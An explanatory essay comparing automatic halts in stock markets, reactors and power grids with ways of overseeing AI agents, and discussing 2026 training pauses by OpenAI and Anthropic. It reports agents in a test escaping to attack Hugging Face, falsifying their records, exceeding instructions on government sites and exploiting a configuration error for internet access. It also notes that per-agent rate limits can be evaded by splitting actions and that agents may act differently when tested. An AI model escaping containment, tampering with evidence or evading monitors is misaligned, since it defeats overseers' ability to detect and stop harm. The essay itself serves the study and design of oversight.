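The simplest equivalent for agents is a limit on how many actions they can take in a given time. If someone needs half an hour to notice and stop a misbehaving agent, and the company can tolerate 100 bad actions, a limit of 200 actions an hour keeps the damage within that margin. As with the linear follower, the rate multiplied by the response time must not exceed the margin. This calculation assumes that every action does about the same harm, so the limit doesn't protect against an agent that can publish a password in one action.

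Many agents working together can also easily get around a limit on each agent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Divided equally among them, the 7,677 actions recorded on the busiest day come to about 11 each, which no reasonable limit would block. The limit has to apply to the whole group, just as Knight needed one for the whole firm.

An automatic halt needs a trigger, as price is in stock markets, but for agents there is no single number that everyone watches. The number of actions is a poor signal. Hugging Face recovered almost as many actions from 9 July, before the agents had entered its servers, as from 12 July, when they had administrator access. Total spending is a better signal for purchasing agents. For a test that is supposed to be closed, any connection to the internet is better still, and a halt on that signal would have stopped OpenAI's test three days before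 the agents took any of Hugging Face's data. A company could also halt a group of agents whose activity was far out of proportion to the task. The SEC criticized Knight for lacking a similar check, one that compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in.

How sensitive the halt should be depends on what a false one costs. If F is the cost of a false halt, H is the harm that a justified halt prevents and p is the probability that the danger is real, halting is worthwhile when

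p > F/(F + H)

If the potential harm is $1 million and a false halt costs $1,000, a company should stop its agents when the probability of harm reaches 0.1%. If a false halt costs $100,000, that threshold rises to about 9%. Stopping a test wastes some computing time, whereas stopping agents that process hospital records or payments could hurt people. Exchanges can tolerate 43 pauses a day because each one lasts a few minutes and affects a single share. Brief halts that affect only a few agents would likewise make false alarms less harmful.

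The comparison with markets is weakest for restarts. An exchange can restart on a timer because traders use the pause to reconsider and place new orders. An agent with a faulty instruction will usually still have it five minutes later, so someone has to find the cause before restarting it. When OpenAI resumed its test after closing one escape route, the agents got back online within a day.

Who can order a halt or a restart depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) distinguishes agents that belong to one organisation, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. One organisation can halt all of its own agents. On a shared platform, the members would have to agree beforehand on who can order a halt, and on the open internet nobody has that power. A partial halt may move the problem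 elsewhere, as the slowdown in New York did in 2010. Similarly, after Hugging Face shut the agents out, they turned to OpenAI's own systems.

With staged permissions, an agent starts with limited powers, such as reading files but not changing them, and gets more as it builds up a good record. Each stage tests the agent only on the situations that arise during that stage. Knight installed its code over several days without noticing the fault, because the orders that triggered it did not arrive until 1 August. An agent that has handled a hundred small refunds correctly may likewise never have received the kind of request it would handle wrongly.

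Knight's attempted rollback shows why operators should halt a system before restoring it to an earlier state. If the staff had disconnected the system first, removing the wrong code would have lost them time instead of money.

Some of these measures are already in use. For example, Claude Code's automated approval hands over to a person after it repeatedly blocks actions. Anthropic has tested how well the system recognises dangerous actions, but those results don't show how much harm this handover prevents.

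Stock markets practise their halts. The systems that distribute American share prices run four tests of the market-wide halt a year, and every exchange has to take part in at least two. An AI company could test its own halts by planting a fault in a copy of its agents' working environment and recording how long the halt took, how many actions got through and whether the agents restarted safely. It could compare these results with how often the same rule stopped the agents on ordinary days.

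## Automatic protection in reactors and power grids

A trading halt gives people a few minutes to think. Designers of nuclear power stations aim to give operators about half an hour, during which automatic systems keep the plant safe. Electricity grids also rely on automatic protection, but some of that protection spread the failure when Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025.

### The 30-minute convention

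A reactor fault can become dangerous within minutes, just when the operators are least likely to understand it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore expects safety systems to start automatically if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes. Its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), adds that the plant should need no human intervention during that time. This affects equipment as well as software. For example, the emergency cooling system must hold enough water to last until people take over.

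The 30-minute figure is a convention based on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms at once and do not yet know what has happened. It does not come from measurements of how fast operators work, and ONR acknowledges that no systematic analysis supports it, since the time people need differs between faults and between plants.

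The British regulator starts the clock when the control room learns that a safety system is needed, while the Western European regulators' association starts it at the event that causes the fault. The association's rule covers only reactors, and it requires operators to practise any earlier action regularly in a full simulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples, and expects each plant to justify its own figures.

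A plant must also show that its operators can finish in time. Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after a fault begins, and the operators need 12 minutes to work out what is wrong and five to open a valve. The plant's safety case can't assume that they start opening the valve before minute 31, or finish before minute 36. If the last safe moment is minute 50, the plant has 14 minutes to spare. If the diagnosis took 40 minutes, the valve would open at minute 46, leaving only four. ONR recommends checking whether a foreseeable delay could have a "cliff edge" effect, in which a slightly later response leads to a far worse outcome.

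People still diagnose the fault and decide what to do next. They may start a safety system before it starts itself, or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to weaken one that is working correctly and still needed. ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks, such as a crane driver responding to an alarm, where the response may come much sooner because the driver is already paying attention and the right action is always to stop.

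### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat, as it does after any shutdown. A relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water.

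Less than three minutes later, the operators switched off one of those pumps and sharply reduced the flow from the other. They could see water rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and they had been trained not to let it fill. They concluded that the reactor had too much water when it was losing water. No instrument showed the water level around the fuel. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

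Water escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

A design that met ONR's expectations would have stopped the operators from cutting back the cooling, but they would still have had to work out what was wrong. They had two hours to do that, and the suggestion to close a backup valve came from a supervisor who had just arrived. ONR warns that the time available is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one.

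A slower oversight process had also failed. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back emergency cooling in much the same situation as at Three Mile Island, without serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions. The company had still not done so when the accident at Three Mile Island happened, 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident.

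### The Iberian blackout

At Three Mile Island, people misjudged a situation that the automatic systems handled correctly. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which cut power to more than 50 million people, is a harder case because operators and automatic systems mostly did what their rules required and the grid still collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the panel's main findings.

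Rising voltage caused the blackout. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth without doing useful work, which engineers call reactive power. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it, including a lightly loaded power line, raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power can't travel far, so each area needs its own way of controlling it.

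In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage in Spain swung in two episodes of a few minutes each, starting at 12:03 and 12:19. The operators reduced exports to France and reconnected spare lines, 10 by Bialek's count and 11 according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). These steps followed an agreed procedure and stopped the swings. But they left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it was still within its limits at 12:32.

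| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and with it 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
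| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Most of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less when they produced less and none once they disconnected. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage at the remaining plants, until it triggered the protection that disconnected more of them.

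The operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power and are unrelated to nuclear reactors. They had switched some of them off when the voltage dipped during the swings, and by 12:32 they had about 58% of the total capacity connected. They had to connect the rest by hand, and *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. The total generation lost in the three large disconnections nearly doubled within a second or two, from 1,082 to 2,010 MW. Under the limit on delayed feedback, a gradual correction would have had to take effect within about three seconds. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

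Better preparation could have prevented the collapse. Several conventional power stations meant to control voltage absorbed the required amount of reactive power less than 75% of the time, and the grid operator did not monitor this in real time. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade.

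The blackout had one feature of rate-induced tipping, since the correction weakened as more plants disconnected. Speed mattered too, because the operators could have connected more coils if the voltage had risen over several minutes. But the simulations that Power Magazine describes varied the grid's reserves but not the speed of the rise, so they don't establish a critical rate.

### How the automatic defences behaved

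Overvoltage protection disconnects a plant from the grid to protect its equipment, but this can cause other plants to disconnect too. Albustami and Taha measured this effect in three standard test grids, using the event in each that they expected to cause the largest cascade. With overvoltage protection, 11, 4 and 17 plants disconnected. Without it, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the voltage at which they would have disconnected, so most of the disconnections resulted from earlier ones. Removing the protection would put equipment at risk. A better remedy was to have the plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, which reduced the disconnections to 2, 0 and 1.

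Spain's settings made a cascade more likely. Its rules allowed the main network to reach 435 kilovolts but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. This left a margin of five kilovolts at most. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages. The transformer near Granada disconnected when the main network was at about 418 kilovolts.

Red Eléctrica (2026), which operates Spain's grid, counts at least nine incorrect disconnections and says its own conduct did not cause the blackout. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel found at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. However, a plant's protection responds to the voltage inside the plant, which can be too high while the main network is within its limits. The panel also could not explain most of the disconnections at 12:33:17. Spain's competition and markets regulator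 opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies in April 2026.

The grid's last defence was load shedding, which automatically cuts off some customers when the frequency falls. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, so cutting demand normally restores the balance. On 28 April, load shedding worked as designed but began only after the voltage had started to surge. The customers it cut off had been absorbing reactive power, and losing them left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose further. Bialek concludes that load shedding made the overvoltage worse, but reports that the blackout would have happened anyway.

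*Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) explains why this defence came too late. The voltage failures, which stayed within Spain and Portugal, happened before the frequency disturbances that spread across the continent. A system triggered by falling frequency can respond only to the later stage. At that stage, one automatic defence did keep the collapse from spreading to the rest of Europe, by disconnecting the lines to France.

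### What automatic protection needs, and what AI agents have

Reactor protection works because engineers can measure the danger, predict what the response will do, bring the plant to a safe state and test the equipment regularly. Load shedding has the same advantages when power is short, but when voltage was rising, it measured the wrong quantity and its response had the wrong effect.

Even a reliable instrument can measure the wrong thing. The operators at Three Mile Island watched the water level in the pressuriser instead of around the fuel, and Spain's grid operator watched the voltage on the main network instead of inside the plants. In a test by Albustami and Taha, their method of predicting cascades had enough data to assess every plant when it used measurements from inside the plants, but it lacked the data for 98% of them when it used only measurements from the main network.

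Monitoring can also miss a violation that is too short to count. According to a part of the final report on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. ENTSO-E's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so no violation was recorded in Spain. Similarly, an alarm that sounds only after an AI agent has misbehaved for some time could miss a fast attack.

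Only a few of the dangers AI agents pose, such as overspending, can be measured well. No comparable gauge shows whether an agent is deceiving its users. Unlike voltage, agents can also tamper with the evidence, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they falsified parts of their records.

Engineers can calculate how much cooling a reactor needs after a shutdown, but Bialek warns that grids are becoming less predictable, because their behaviour increasingly depends on the software of thousands of inverters, the devices that connect solar and wind plants to the grid. The controls of one such plant caused the first of the swings on 28 April. Around 2010, engineers agreed that wind and solar could not supply more than about 20–25% of a grid's power without serious problems, but the limit in Ireland is now 80%. Spain expanded its wind and solar power faster than it changed how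 it controlled the grid.

Groups of AI agents are even less predictable, and their safeguards could interact as the Spanish plants' protection did. Suppose each agent stops when overloaded and passes its tasks to the others. One halt would then increase the load on the remaining agents and could cause another to stop. A company can't discover this by testing each agent's halt separately.

A halt must also leave the system in a safe state. Shutting down the reactor at Three Mile Island was not enough, because the fuel still needed cooling. A power plant that disconnects may be safe, but the grid loses its power, and Spain needed up to 16 hours to restore electricity everywhere after its blackout. If a company stops an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records, some of them may be missing when a doctor needs them. That agent needs a fallback, such as finishing the current record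 and then handing over to a person.

AI companies could test their safeguards better than grid operators can, because they can rehearse a halt on a copy of the system, while operators cannot deliberately black out a country for a test. The panel recommends realistic grid-restart tests every three years, and a check after every unexpected disconnection to find faulty settings before they contribute to a larger failure. A company could review every unexpected halt of its agents for the same reason. Tests can still miss problems, though. For example, checking that load shedding starts when the frequency falls would not have revealed that shedding load raises the voltage. An AI agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test.

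A closed test of AI agents comes closest to meeting all four conditions, since an outside connection is easy to detect and stopping every agent has a predictable and mostly harmless effect. Yet under OpenAI's new rules, agents can keep running for about an hour after even the most serious alerts, while staff learn of the alarm and check whether it is false. In a reactor, the automatic systems act first and the operators use the half hour to find out why. An automatic system could likewise pause every agent in a closed test as soon as the alert sounds, and staff could then decide whether to resume. A false alarm would then waste about an hour of computing time.

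## Delaying AI development

Automatic halts help overseers act sooner. AI companies can also slow AI development to give overseers more time before a more powerful model arrives. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both put off some of their training for weeks at a time. How much a delay helps depends on how fast development is moving and whether it returns to its old pace afterwards.

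### How fast AI research is speeding up

In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

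If METR's estimate is typical, r, the driver's rate of change, has doubled in a year. A linear follower's lag settles at r/k, so it doubles too unless the overseers also get faster. The security team that faced two new attack methods a day had a steady lag of 20 methods. At four a day, its lag would settle at 40, and halving the pace of AI development would only return it to the previous year's 20. METR's estimate covers one company and tasks with clear instructions, so it may not hold for the whole industry or for messier work.

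Progress could keep accelerating because each model can help build the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the largest AI companies. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave the faster progress since the summer as one of two reasons for slowing down, and he wanted companies to pace their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

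### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By early August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Amodei also signed.

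Frontier lab employees signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace AI development, but not for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz considers this distinction, and the choice of "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown", important to the letter's success. Preparing a way to slow development would shorten a later response, much as stock exchanges save time by agreeing on trading halts beforehand, but someone would still have to decide when to use it.

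The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms of the request. Some critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, or thought them naive about China. Others asked why the companies needed the government to stop work they could stop themselves. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) responds to the first criticism as a signatory who knows other signatories and believes they are sincere. This does not explain why the companies need the government, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that a company can stop some of its own work.

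### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Companies train a model in stages. It first learns from an enormous amount of data in pretraining, then attempts tasks in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs went ahead.

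The second pause came on 25 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes it to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It resumed training four weeks later, after barring internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

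On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from model development to safety and security work.

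| Measure | Length | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, announced in August | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work |
| OpenAI's pause in training its latest models, September | 4 weeks | Not specified |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least 6 weeks, more if safety work is not ready by January | Smaller-scale research |
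| Anthropic's pause in general release of new frontier models | Until it improves its filters against misuse | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable | 14 days for each such model, as an experiment | Other uses of the model |

### A later ramp or a gentler one

A one-off delay makes the driver start rising later but at the same rate, while slower development makes it rise more slowly. For example, the security team deals with a tenth of its open attack methods each day and starts with a lag of 20 methods. New methods could either stop appearing for ten days and then return to two a day, or drop permanently to one a day.

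| Day | Lag with a ten-day pause | Lag at half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| 20 | 15.3 | 11.4 |
| 30 | 18.3 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 19.9 | 10.0 |

The pause helps more than the lower rate at first, but most of its benefit is gone by day 30. Under the stricter limit of 15 open methods, the pause would keep the team within its margin for only about 16 days. The lower rate halves the lag for as long as that rate stays in place.

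A pause can have a lasting effect if the team uses it to get faster. With a tool built during the ten days that let it clear a fifth of the open methods each day instead of a tenth, the team's lag would settle at 10 even after new methods began arriving at two a day again.

If the driver grows exponentially, the gap between it and the overseer keeps growing. For an overseer with a response time of one year and a driver that doubles every year, delaying the driver's whole trajectory by six weeks makes the gap about 8% smaller on any given date, but the gap still reaches every size it would have reached, just six weeks later. If the driver doubled every two years instead, the gap would shrink from 41% of the driver's level to 26% and take twice as long to double.

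Repeated delays can lower the rate of AI progress. Suppose a company builds a new frontier model every 12 weeks and depends entirely on each one to develop the next. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 14 weeks and slow progress by 14%. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would slow progress by 42% to 52%. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

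Monitoring can also slow AI development for as long as it is in place. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the total supply of computing power were fixed, OpenAI could run those models about a sixth less.

A company can also set its pace of development according to the state of its safety work. OpenAI's condition for resuming training and Anthropic's option to extend its delay both do this to some extent. If the number of new attack methods a day fell by 0.1 for every method still open, the security team's lag would settle at 10, with one new method appearing each day. Amodei wants legislation to work similarly, blocking more capable models until safety and security have improved enough. But someone has to measure the lag, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks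 the present science of risk assessment makes contested judgments unavoidable. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research.

### What Anthropic's six weeks are worth

The AI Futures Project modelled how much each of Anthropic's measures would delay later advances. All the figures are medians, and Lifland describes those for the longer wait as highly uncertain.

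| Measure | Advance | Postponed by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

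The first estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research, which accounts for most of what drives progress, continues during the delay. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that this research will make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". That is hard to reconcile with a net delay of only 2 to 3 days out of six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but a slight correction would not close that gap.

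The estimates for the waits depend on Anthropic or the law applying them consistently. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, but in the model it lasts throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The longer wait is modeled as starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, the comparison supports the arithmetic above, since a short recurring wait causes more total delay than a longer one-time wait.

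A delay of 2 to 3 days is negligible for a legislature. The European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, roughly 200 times as long. Anthropic's security staff may gain much more time. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that does not exist yet, so the staff get the full six weeks to prepare for that danger, however much the company's other research advances in the meantime.

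### Objections and replies

The first objection is that rivals will carry on. A delay by the leading company holds back the frontier at most until its closest rival catches up. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were a month ahead of its closest rival, its six-week delay would hold back the frontier by a month at most.

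Coordination could remove that limit. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed pausing voluntarily together with rival companies. Protesters in San Francisco had already called on the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Such a promise commits no company to pausing alone, but it has no effect if even one major company refuses.

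Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

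Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also considers the 14-day wait far too short. It would add only 84 days over the six further model generations Häggström imagines. Häggström compares Anthropic to a motorist driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. The canyon's edge is a fixed threshold, so a slower car still goes over it, only later. Pacing works better if the danger comes from moving too fast for safety work to keep up, or if the extra time lets researchers find the threshold.

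Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and slower AI research could delay other cures. But the same research makes models both dangerous and useful, so if the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it probably postpones most benefits by about as little. A pause in general release has larger drawbacks because it withholds a finished model. Willison (2026) pointed out in June that companies earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up.

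Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will put pressure on its rivals. For instance, new employees can tell the companies they turned down that Anthropic's safety practices influenced their choice. Mowshowitz objects that by staying at the front of the race, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to go faster. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, so Anthropic's delay is a better precedent for acting before something goes wrong.

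A delay can set a precedent only if outsiders believe it is real. In a discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Independent evaluators with access to the company's training schedule could check directly, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.
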